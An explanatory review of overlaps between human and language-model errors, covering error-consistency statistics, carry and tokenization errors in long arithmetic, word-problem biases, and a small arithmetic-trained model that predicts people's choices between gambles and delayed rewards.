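# What shared strengths and weaknesses of humans and language models reveal about learning

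## How people and language models are compared, and four ways to explain an overlap

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text, and usually train further to act as an assistant. People and language models learn in very different ways, yet they share many strengths and weaknesses. For example, both make mistakes in long sums, and both reason worse when a valid conclusion sounds false. An overlap is a strength, weakness or error pattern that people and models share.

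Psychologists study overlaps because a model that makes the same mistakes as people might help explain why people make them. Overlaps also matter for forecasting how AI systems will behave, since one argument is that systems that learn like people will have similar values. Both uses depend on why a given overlap exists.

### What a language model is

Models take in and produce text in units called tokens. A token is often a whole word, but it can be part of a word or a group of up to three digits. For example, the open model Pythia splits "Nine", which a person reads as a single word, into two tokens (Shah and Varma, 2025, *The potential*).

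The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, which *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes. The network starts with random values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections. At each position in a passage, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. After "I wrote a", a good model gives "letter" or "book" a high probability and "waffle" a low one. The training program then looks up the token that came next and adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the same input would give that token a higher probability. Internet text contains summaries and worked sums, so a network that predicts such text well has to get some of the summaries and sums right.

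After pretraining, post-training shapes how the model behaves. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Its post-training used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

Reasoning models get extra post-training of this kind so that they write out intermediate steps before answering. A network can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so writing out steps lets it do more before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, review evidence that giving a model room to write more steps can let it solve a problem it had failed.

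### How a person learns and how a model learns

The most obvious difference between people and language models is how much language they learn from. Children receive between 10 million and 100 million words during early development, according to *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026), while large models often train on 1 to 10 trillion. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the 100 million words a 13-year-old may have encountered with about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. Words and tokens do not convert exactly, but the gap is roughly 100,000-fold.

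Children and language models also learn from different kinds of data. A child hears "cup" while looking at a cup and holding it. Shah and Varma stress that children learn through several senses at once and that language models have no body. Some newer models also train on images, which reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it. A child's actions also change what the child sees next, whereas a model's predictions during pretraining don't change the text that follows. Reinforcement learning is closer to a child's situation because the model's output determines the reward.

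Even so, developers choose that reward, whereas people are born with hunger, pain and a liking for sweet things. McCoy and colleagues draw an analogy with the taste for sweet and fatty food, which can do harm where such food is easy to get. They argue that pretraining similarly leaves models with a tendency towards probable text that persists on tasks where probability should not matter.

### Four explanations of an overlap

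Given such different upbringings, why would people and models make the same mistakes?

The shared-data explanation is that models copy patterns in text that people wrote. If most people who write about a trick question fall for it, the wrong answer is the most likely continuation. The shared-learning explanation is that brains and networks learn or compute in similar ways. For example, they might have a similar inductive bias, which is a tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. The shared-task explanation is that the problem itself tends to produce the same answers and errors in any capable learner. A longer sum, for instance, gives both people and models more chances to make a mistake. The fourth explanation is coincidence, where the causes are unrelated. A person might misread a number because they are tired, while a model might get it wrong because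 of how its digits are split into tokens.

These accounts predict different results when researchers change the training text or the architecture (the layout of the network), or when they compare weaker models with stronger ones.

| Explanation | The training text changes | The architecture changes | The model becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | The overlap follows the text, and disappears if the human pattern does | The overlap stays, provided the new network fits the text equally well | Better text prediction brings the model closer to what people write, errors included; rewards for correct answers pull it away |
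| Shared learning | The overlap stays, even with text that no person wrote | The overlap weakens or shifts in networks with a different inductive bias | No firm prediction: the overlap may persist, or fade as more data outweighs the bias |
| Shared task | The overlap stays as long as the text still teaches the task | The overlap stays in any learner that can do the task | Correct answers converge, and the remaining errors gather on problems that are hard for any solver |
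| Coincidence | The overlap has no reason to survive | The overlap has no reason to survive | The overlap comes and goes without a pattern |

The explanations can also combine, which is the main difficulty in using the table. Suppose people get a hard task wrong and write down their wrong answers, and a model learns from that text. Shared data is then the immediate cause of the model's errors, and the difficulty of the task is the underlying cause. Retraining the model on text without these errors would show whether it needs human examples to make them.

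Retraining a leading model for every such question would cost far too much, so researchers mostly use small ones. In a "controlled rearing" design, they train the same model on different data. Feng and colleagues trained small networks on transcripts of speech recorded in the homes of 20 young children. On a grammar test where guessing scores 50%, a version of the early language model GPT-2 averaged about 55% when trained on one family's speech and 67% when trained on speech from all 20 families. A model with a different architecture, GPT-BERT, also scored 67% when trained on the pooled speech. Changing the training text therefore affected scores here much more than changing the architecture, though the pooled text was also much larger.

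In the same experiment, the probability that the networks gave to individual words correlated with when children learn those words. Feng and colleagues suggest that this overlap may arise because properties of the speech influence both learners. That is close to a shared-data explanation but differs because the children were not copying test answers, and both kinds of learner had to be sensitive to the same features of the speech.

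### Why equal scores prove little

These explanations assume that an overlap exists, but similar average scores are weak evidence of one. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), for example, compared people with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on questions about a collection of 800 documents. Both used the same search engine, and both got 82.2% right. But people alone solved 54 of the questions, and the model alone solved another 53. They also failed in different ways. When only the people failed, they had usually found the right page but misunderstood it (64% of cases), while the model, when it alone failed, had opened the wrong document as often as it had misread the right page.

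What counts for more is item-level agreement, the degree to which people and models fail on the same individual questions. Raw agreement won't do as a measure, because two accurate solvers agree on most questions by luck. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore adapted a statistic from the social sciences, Cohen's kappa, and named the result error consistency:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

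If two solvers each get 80% of questions right and their errors are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they should agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. On a 100-question test, they would both miss 15 of the same questions, compared with the 4 expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when the solvers miss exactly the same questions.

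The same 90% agreement would not show that two solvers with 95% accuracy are alike, because they would be expected to agree 90.5% of the time even if their errors were independent. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses this figure to show how much raw agreement simply reflects accuracy.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when two solvers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other if it answered the rest independently. They also found that kappa is undefined when both solvers are perfect, noisy even with 400 questions (the margin of uncertainty is about 0.2 wide), and capped when the solvers' accuracies differ. If people score 80% and a model scores 95%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.35, even if people also miss every question that the model misses. Kappa may therefore fall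 for a new, stronger model only because the model scores higher.

In the document study, kappa was 0.24 between people and Gemini 3 Pro, but about 0.43 between pairs of models with similar accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues had found a larger gap in image recognition. In one of their experiments, kappa was 0.33 between two people, but 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was also 0.07 between people and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. Between the two networks it was 0.71. They made similar errors despite their very different architectures, which suggests that the errors came from the training images or the task they shared. Newer vision models agree more with people, with values between 0.15 and 0.45 in *LAION-C* (2025).

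Similar patterns appear in work with text. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared the sentences that readers and models picked out of documents. As models improved, their agreement with readers rose until it matched the agreement between two readers, then levelled off. Agreement between models kept rising, to 4.4 times the level between readers. Stronger models can therefore agree with a reader as much as another reader does and still have much in common that people lack.

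Comparisons also depend on how the people were tested, so a claim that a model has "reached human level" may reflect the test conditions more than the model's ability. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people questions about images under four viewing conditions and put the same questions to 20 models. Thirteen of the models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. The team also audited 101 published benchmark reports and found that 52 gave no human score and almost none of the others described the viewing conditions.

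High item-level agreement doesn't show that two solvers use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which use different procedures but always return the same list. Kappa is also computed only from whether each answer is right or wrong, so two solvers who miss a question count as agreeing even if their wrong answers differ. Matching wrong answers are stronger evidence of a shared method, particularly when many wrong answers were possible.

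### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists separate competence, what a system knows or represents, from performance, what it does on a particular test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with infants, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. The same infants stare for longer, as if surprised, when an object in a puppet show floats without support. They had expected it to fall, but their poor motor control had hidden this. Sometimes a difference remains on a fairer test. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language, but he still failed to master its grammar.

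Comparisons with language models have gone wrong in the same way. In a case that Millière and Rathkopf recount, people outperformed models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

A test's format can also hide more competence in some test-takers than in others. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested grammar by asking models which of two sentences was more correct, and also by checking which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Models scored lower when asked directly, and the gap was largest in models with fewer parameters and less training. The incidental demands of a test also lower young children's scores more than adults'. This is itself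 an overlap between people and models, and quite possibly a shared-task one, since any weak solver has less capacity left to handle the format.

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with competence too quickly. A model that had only stored a table of sums would pass many arithmetic tests but fail on sums outside the table. But as Millière and Rathkopf argue, a model that adds by a general method different from ours is still competent at addition. A method can therefore work on new cases without being the human method, and only whether it is the human method bears on shared learning.

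Post-training can change a model's performance while leaving much of its underlying competence unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters before and after post-training, and its central finding is that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. An error that appears only in the finished assistant may therefore come from the step between representation and answer. For three of the six models, the developers released copies saved after each stage of post-training, so researchers can trace the stage at which a human-like error first appears.

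## Arithmetic: long sums, carrying and word problems

Arithmetic is convenient for comparing people with language models because every answer is right or wrong, researchers can choose the exact numbers, and psychologists have recorded people's mistakes for decades. People and models both do worse as sums get longer, and both make mistakes with carrying. But they often get different sums wrong, which suggests that their mistakes have different causes.

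### How people do sums in their heads

Adults mostly remember the answers to small sums instead of working them out. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* describes a classic experiment in which first graders adding two numbers took about 410 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, as if they were counting up from the larger one. Adults took 20 milliseconds longer per unit, which seemed too fast for counting.

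Memory is less reliable for larger products. Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues (2016), in *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, collected answers to over 90,000 problems from 513 people playing an arithmetic game. The line they fitted to the errors predicts an error rate of about 3% for 2 × 3 and 17% for 8 × 9. *Perceiving fingers in single-digit arithmetic problems* reports a similar gap, with 96.7% accuracy on small products and 79% on large ones.

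One likely reason is that people practise large products less at school. Another is that multiplication facts interfere with each other. According to *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries*, 8 × 6 may bring to mind 56, the answer to a neighbouring problem, as well as 48. *The two-network framework of number processing* discusses the idea that facts sharing digits, such as 3 × 9 = 27 and 3 × 7 = 21, may also interfere with each other, making them harder to learn. In the phone game, 43% of wrong products were neighbours of the correct one in the times table. Someone who gets 6 × 8 wrong is more likely to answer 42 or 54 than 47 or 49.

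Spanish speakers were faster at products that rhyme when said in the right order, such as "seis por cuatro es veinticuatro". So people's memory for arithmetic seems to depend partly on the language they learned it in.

Longer sums also need working memory, the limited store that holds information while a person uses it. Furst and Hitch (2000), in *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory*, showed students two three-digit numbers for four seconds and asked them to write down the total, starting with the units. The students made no errors on sums without carrying, but got 22.2% wrong with one carry and 25.9% wrong with two.

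In a second experiment, the numbers stayed on the screen while the students alternated between reciting letters and days of the week. They still got only about 1% of the sums without carrying wrong, but they got about 45% wrong when the sums had two carries. Their recitation also got worse as the sums required more carrying, so the two tasks probably competed for the same mental resource.

In that experiment, 50.7% of the errors were forgotten carries, as when 245 + 162 becomes 307. Only 10.0% were carries that the sum didn't need. Furst and Hitch suggest that moving on to the next column without carrying is the stronger habit, and that people have to interrupt it to carry. Imbo, Vandierendonck and Vergauwe give a simpler explanation, that people have to store the carried digit and sometimes lose it. *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic* cites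 evidence of the effect from childhood to old age.

### Long sums in language models

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of addition that researchers at Google published in February 2026. They gave models pairs of random numbers between 1 and 100 digits long, with 100 problems at each length. The prompt asked for just the answer, though some of the models were reasoning models. Every model that worked without tools became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, but it sometimes didn't run any or copied the result wrongly. By the time the paper came out, AI systems had won medals at international mathematics competitions, whereas people usually master addition long before proofs.

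Most of the mistakes came from misalignment or from what Bie and colleagues call close carries. In a misalignment error, the model adds as though one of the numbers were shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. Shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that begins 567900 counts as a misalignment.

A close carry error happens when a column adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry into it, and the model either carries from the 9 or fails to carry from the 10. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units add up to 10, so a model that fails to carry writes a number in the twenties.

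Together, these errors account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the numbers.

Close carry errors seem to be largely independent of one another. Suppose that a model has a probability p of getting each close carry wrong, and that a sum contains n of them. The chance of getting them all right is then:

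(1 − p)^n

If p is 2% and n is 15, a typical value for 75-digit numbers, the chance is 0.98^15, or about 74%. Bie and colleagues used this model to predict where the first carry error would fall in sums with exactly 15 close carries. The prediction was closest for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted on the last close carry.

The same formula would apply to any solver with a constant chance of slipping at each step, so the task itself could explain why long sums are harder for both people and models. The formula doesn't fit Furst and Hitch's students well. If one carry led to an error 22.2% of the time, two independent carries should have led to errors 39% of the time, but the students got only 25.9% wrong. However, only 18 students took that version of the test, with three problems of each type, and they probably differed in skill, so these results can't rule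 out the formula for people.

Misalignment errors follow a pattern that people have no reason to share. GPT-5 is less accurate when the length of the numbers is not a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, groups digits in threes from the left, which leaves a shorter token at the end of these numbers. For example, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7.

GPT-4o groups digits in the same way, and Claude Opus 4.1 appears to. When these two models misalign numbers, they most often shift them by three places. Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which seem to take digits one at a time, usually shift numbers by one place. They also misalign numbers more often overall, so larger tokens may help as well as harm. People can line up columns badly on paper, but they don't read in tokens, so 9-digit numbers should not be easier for them than 8-digit numbers.

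### Word problems and the missing carry effect

Two years earlier, Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, had tested whether smaller models had the same difficulties with word problems as children. They separated three steps: understanding the text, planning the calculation and doing the sum. For each step, they generated 500 pairs of problems, with one feature changed between the two problems in each pair. The problems were new, so they were unlikely to have been in the models' training data. They tested eight versions of the open models LLaMA2, Mistral and Mixtral.

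To test understanding, researchers varied the wording of word problems. Suppose Alice has 5 apples and the question is how many Bob has. "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" correctly suggests subtraction. "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" means the same thing, but the word "more" wrongly suggests addition. Children find this version harder, and the models also did worse on it. The larger LLaMA2 chat model, when it wrote out its steps, solved 67.0% of problems with the helpful wording and 28.6% with the misleading wording.

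Children also find comparisons like these harder than transfers, where Alice gives Bob 3 apples, even if the sum is the same. Most of the models also had this bias. The instruction-tuned version of Mixtral solved 98.2% of transfers and 83.8% of comparisons when it wrote out its steps. An exception was the base version of Mistral, which did better on comparisons than on transfers when it wrote out its steps.

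Writing out steps usually widened both gaps, perhaps partly because models that answered directly often solved fewer than 20% of the problems, which left little room for a gap.

For the final step, Opedal and colleagues compared three-digit sums with and without a carry. Here the models mostly stopped resembling children. Mistral 7B, answering directly, got 72.4% right without a carry and 72.0% with one. The LLaMA2 models showed gaps of 4.8 to 7.0 percentage points when answering directly, but only one of the four was significant at the 1% level. Opedal and colleagues concluded that the models lacked the carry effect, perhaps because they don't have the working-memory limits that cause it in people.

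This seems to conflict with the Google results, where so many errors involved carrying. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, suggest a way to reconcile them. People who add on paper start with the units, so they work out any carry before they reach the next column. A language model normally writes its answer from left to right, so it has to predict a carry before it reaches the column that produces it. Baeumel and colleagues found that models seem to look only one column ahead.

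This is often enough. In 252 + 163, the tens add up to 11, so a 1 must carry into the hundreds, and Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B reliably got such sums right. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether a 1 carries into the hundreds depends on the units. Both models often got the first digit wrong in sums like this. They had the same trouble with 256 + 142 because its tens also add up to 9, even though it needs no carrying.

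Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a model that guesses in these cases would get 97.4% of first digits right. Their calculation assumes that every column total from 0 to 18 is equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 comes up 10% of the time, so guessing would give about 95%. Without worked examples in the prompt, Mistral got 94.6% and Gemma 97.1%, so Gemma does somewhat better than the simple rule.

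The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Opedal and colleagues compared sums that contain a carry with sums that don't, but the difficulty for these models comes from uncertainty about whether to carry. With random digits, the tens (before any carry) add up to 9 in about 18% of three-digit additions that need no carrying, and in about 6% of those that do. Sums without carrying might then be slightly harder for a model that looks one column ahead. This explanation is less secure for subtraction, which Opedal and colleagues also tested, because Baeumel and colleagues studied only addition.

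It also means that people and models may make carrying errors on largely different sums. People should find 252 + 163 harder than 256 + 142 because it has a carry. A model that looks one column ahead should do better on 252 + 163. Giving both the same list of sums would test this directly.

### What happens inside a network that adds

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked for the source of these errors inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry into each column as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential, and then rounds it down:

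carry potential = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the total in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, it will sometimes land on the wrong side of a whole number. As this predicts, errors were common when the carry potential was close to a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fit the errors best.

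This would also explain why columns that add up to 9 cause trouble. For the hundreds column, the carry potential is 1.02 in 147 + 255 and 0.98 in 256 + 142. With the same amount of noise, the model would get the carry wrong about a third of the time. In 252 + 163, where the carry potential is 1.15, it would get the carry wrong about 0.1% of the time.

To check that the carry was the weak point, Wen and colleagues trained probes, simple programs that read a quantity from a network's internal activity. They computed each digit from a column total and a carry, taking one from the probes and using the true value for the other. With the true carry, 96.0% of digits were right, compared with 90.5% with the true column total.

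People's errors don't look like the result of this kind of noise. The noise in Wen and colleagues' formula is as likely to add an unneeded carry as to remove a needed one, given the same distance from a whole number. But Furst and Hitch's students forgot carries about five times as often as they added unneeded ones.

Being able to read a carry from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Wen and colleagues pushed Qwen3-4B's final-layer activity toward a higher carry and could change the digit it produced. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, applied a stricter test to the open model Olmo-3-7B, in which changing one incoming carry had to alter only one digit of the answer. Probes could read the carry, but replacing the model's internal activity with activity from a matched problem never gave the predicted answer in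 64 attempts. A second method worked in at most 12.5% of cases. The network may spread the carry over many parts, or these methods may have missed the right ones.

Networks also seem to reach an answer in several ways at once. Bie and colleagues summarise work by Nikankin and colleagues (2025), mostly on Llama models, which found that a sum activates several independent, flawed mechanisms that each push towards the right answer. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes earlier evidence that some components estimate the size of an answer while others do exact remainder arithmetic, such as working out whether the answer is odd or even.

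Bolton and colleagues' multiplication tests partly fit this picture. When the small model Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. But the Llama and Gemma models they tested didn't show the odd-even pattern, so not all networks learn it.

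Models' representations of the size of numbers look more human. People are slower to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, such as 4 and 5. *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (Shah, Marupudi and colleagues, 2023) measured how similar models' internal representations of different numbers were, and assumed that numbers with more similar representations would take longer to compare. On that assumption, models with several architectures showed this effect and two related ones. Because the similarity to people appeared across architectures, it probably comes from the training text or the structure of numbers.

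### Why long multiplication needs intermediate steps

Multiplication is harder than addition because each digit of the answer depends on many smaller products. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on 10 of the 16 pairs of digits.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small two-layer network on multiplication problems. When the training examples contained only questions and answers, the network solved fewer than 1% of new problems. It learned the digits near the ends of the answer but never those in the middle, and a 12-layer network did no better. But the two-layer network solved 100% of new problems when the examples at first included written working, which the researchers gradually removed until only the answer was left.

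The successful network had learned to multiply pairs of digits, store the products at earlier positions in the text and retrieve them later. The failed network had the capacity to do the same, but ordinary training didn't teach it to. University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that the same two-layer design reached 99% accuracy without any written working once the researchers also trained it to keep track of the running total.

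*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that a network has to link distant digits in multiplication only because the numbers are written in a single line. When the digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on its neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. People do something similar when they write partial products in rows. The small network's design is specific to multiplication, so its success doesn't show that a language model could learn the method from ordinary text, but it does suggest that the layout causes much of the difficulty.

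Leading models have since improved greatly. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tested models on seven multiplications, five times each, up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, no model solved the largest. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right.

sanand0 doesn't state whether the models could use tools, but the examples from the 2025 run show some of them writing out their working. One, o3-mini, replaced 8,901,234 with 9,000,000 − 98,766 to make the calculation easier, which is a trick that people use too.

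Small models still struggle when they have to answer immediately. In an October 2026 test by Bolton and colleagues, Qwen3.5-2B solved 56.4% of multiplications overall but only 26.5% when both numbers had three digits. Accuracy also fell as the number of carries rose, though problems with more carries also tend to have larger digits.

Writing out steps doesn't always help, either. In November 2026, Dalton compared Olmo-3-7B at three stages of post-training on additions of two, four and six digits. Written steps brought a significant improvement, of 6.2 percentage points, only after the last stage, reinforcement learning. That gain was not significantly larger than the gain after the first stage, so on its own it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning made the difference. But when Dalton swapped the written steps between versions, all three did best with steps from the final version,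 which suggests that reinforcement learning made the steps themselves more useful.

### Which explanation fits each overlap

The shared-task explanation fits the effect of length best. It probably also explains why intermediate steps help, since long multiplication produces many partial results that any solver has to keep somewhere. People keep them on paper or in working memory, and models keep them in written tokens or internal activity.

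Carrying is the only part of column addition in which one column affects another, so any solver is likely to make mistakes there. The task itself therefore explains why both people and models struggle with carrying. But people seem to forget carries because of habit or limited memory, while models seem to misjudge them because they write the answer from left to right, so the resemblance between their errors is closer to coincidence. If this is right, a model that writes the units first should avoid most of its errors in columns that add up to 9.

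There is less evidence about the times table. Zimmerman and colleagues describe a simple network model of human memory in which neighbouring products compete. The model accounts for many of the patterns in people's answers. If the shared-learning explanation is right, language models might also confuse neighbouring products. Bolton and colleagues tested every one-digit product, but they analysed the size and parity of the errors, not whether the wrong answers were neighbours in the table.

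Opedal and colleagues favour the shared-data explanation for word problems. Adults also do worse when the wording is misleading, so the text they write may contain the same bias. The task itself could also be responsible, because a solver has to turn a misleading sentence around before using it. The shared-data explanation is weaker for the difference between transfer and comparison problems, because adults presumably write most of the training text, and Opedal and colleagues knew of no evidence that adults show this difference.

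Retraining a small model on word problems that use each wording equally often would help separate these explanations. Training on controlled material can also reveal similarities between models and people outside arithmetic. For example, a model trained only on sums can predict people's choices between gambles.

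## Choices between gambles: a model trained only on sums

Choosing between gambles is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose Alice can take $16 for certain, or a gamble that pays $40 with probability 0.4 and $1 with probability 0.6. The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff over many plays. To find it, she multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results:

expected value = 0.4 × $40 + 0.6 × $1 = $16.60

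If Alice cared only about the average, she would take the gamble. Valuing a delayed reward takes a similar calculation, which multiplies the reward by a discount factor for each day of waiting. With a factor of 0.99 per day, $10 in four days is worth $10 × 0.99⁴ = $9.61 today.

People's choices depart from these calculations in well-known ways, and so do those of some language models. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* whether a model could learn these patterns from sums alone, without any text written by people.

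### How people depart from expected value

The best-known account of risky choice is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. It replaces amounts of money with a subjective value:

value of gaining x = x^α
value of losing x = −λ × x^β

In experiments, α and β usually lie between 0.5 and 0.9, so each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. If α is 0.5, $16 is worth 4 and $40 is worth 6.3. The gamble is then worth 0.4 × 6.3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.1, which is less than 4, so Alice should take the certain $16. She should still take it if α is 0.9. λ is about 2.25, so losing $10 hurts roughly twice as much as winning $10 pleases.

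Prospect theory also replaces each probability p with a distorted weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains, γ = 0.61, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5% and a 99% chance as about 91%. The extra weight on small chances helps explain why people buy lottery tickets.

People are especially drawn to immediate rewards. The hyperbolic discounting model represents this by dividing a reward x by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. If k is 0.05 per day, $60 in ten days is worth $40 now, so someone offered the choice prefers $50 today. But if both payments are 60 days further away, the $50 is worth $12.50 and the $60 is worth $13.33, so the same person prefers to wait for the $60. A fixed daily discount factor can't produce this reversal because the extra delay would shrink both rewards by the same proportion.

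### Arithmetic-GPT

Earlier researchers had found that GPT-3, an early large language model, avoided risks and losses much as people do. But its training text may have included descriptions of the experiments. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model, Arithmetic-GPT, from scratch. It had about 10 million parameters, and its vocabulary contained only numbers, arithmetic symbols and a few special marks, such as one for an unknown probability. They trained it on a million computer-generated equations such as 0.5*100=+50.

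The data came in two main versions. In the uniform version, every probability from 0 to 1 was equally common, and so was every amount from 0 to 300. The realistic version used frequencies that earlier researchers had measured. Its probabilities followed a Beta(0.27, 0.27) distribution, which matches how often English phrases describe different probabilities. About 60% of these are below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% in the uniform version. Its amounts followed a power law that matches payments from British bank accounts, in which an amount near 10 is about nine times as common as one near 100.

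After training, Zhu and colleagues froze the model and gave it problems from four experiments with people, written as sums. Alice's choice, for example, would become the certain amount minus the expected value of the gamble. They recorded the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent an input inside the network, and used them in a regression to predict how often people chose each option. The procedure had not used human choices before this regression.

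The table shows the percentage of the variation in people's choices that each method explained. The networks' figures come from problems held out from fitting. The last three rows come from fits to all the problems.

| Basis of the prediction | Gambles, 13,006 problems | Gambles, 270 problems | Delays, 4,794 problems | Delays, 9,853 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 57.7 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 83.7 |
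| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform numbers | 56.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| Realistic numbers, spoiled answers | 38.5 | 33.6 | 55.3 | 68.3 |
| Uniform numbers, spoiled answers | 38.5 | 21.9 | 51.1 | 54.0 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 33.1 | 23.5 | 15.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, problems as text | 54.0 | 35.0 | 52.7 | 89.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, problems as sums | 38.6 | 20.8 | 54.9 | 87.6 |
| Network trained on human choices | 62.3 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 84.9 |
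| Prospect theory | 51.5 | 54.2 | – | – |
| Hyperbolic discounting | – | – | 53.4 | 36.1 |
| Expected or present value alone | 31.6 | 43.9 | 41.7 | 26.1 |

Zhu and colleagues' main figures for the realistic version are higher (70.8%, 65.5%, 67.8% and 95.5%) because they come from fits to all the problems. The held-out figures are a fairer test, because the regression could use three embeddings of 320 numbers each, while prospect theory has only a few adjustable parameters. Even on held-out problems, Arithmetic-GPT did better than the psychological theories in three of the four datasets. It also did better than Llama 3, a model about 7,000 times its size, in three of the four.

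The model clearly benefited from learning to calculate. When the researchers corrupted the training answers with random plus and minus signs, the figure for the largest set of gambles fell from 57.7% to 38.5%. The amount of practice mattered less, since a model trained on 10,000 equations predicted choices about as well as one trained on a million. A network with only 30,000 parameters did much worse.

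Training on realistic numbers improved the predictions by only 1.3 percentage points for the largest set of gambles and 2.2 for the largest set of delayed choices. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the experiments may have covered too narrow a range of problems to show a bigger difference. Matching real life more closely didn't always help, since a model trained on amounts that followed a steeper power law than the bank payments predicted the delayed choices slightly better, at 85.9%.

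### Where the human-like part comes from

When an ordinary language model avoids a risky gamble, it may be copying people who wrote about avoiding risks. Arithmetic-GPT can't be doing this, because its training data contained no sentences and no choices. This is the main strength of the design, since tests of ordinary models can't rule out such copying while the models' training data remain secret.

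However, Arithmetic-GPT made no choices itself. The regression that turned its embeddings into predictions was fitted to people's choices, so the human biases could have come from the regression. Even an untrained network, whose embeddings are essentially random, explained a third of the variation in the largest set of gambles. A model's own choices can also differ greatly from the predictions made from its embeddings. When Zhu and colleagues asked Llama 3 to choose, its preferences explained between 3.0% and 14.2% of the variation in people's choices.

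Better evidence comes from an analysis that didn't involve human choices. Zhu and colleagues placed the model's embeddings of different probabilities, amounts and discount factors along a single line and looked at the spacing. When the model was trained on realistic numbers, the spacing resembled the curves of prospect theory and hyperbolic discounting. Its γ was 0.58, close to the human 0.61, and its k was 0.08, within the usual range. But its α and β were 0.42 and 0.45, just below the human range, and its λ was 1.4, well below the human 2.25. The spacing also had jumps, unlike the smooth human curves.

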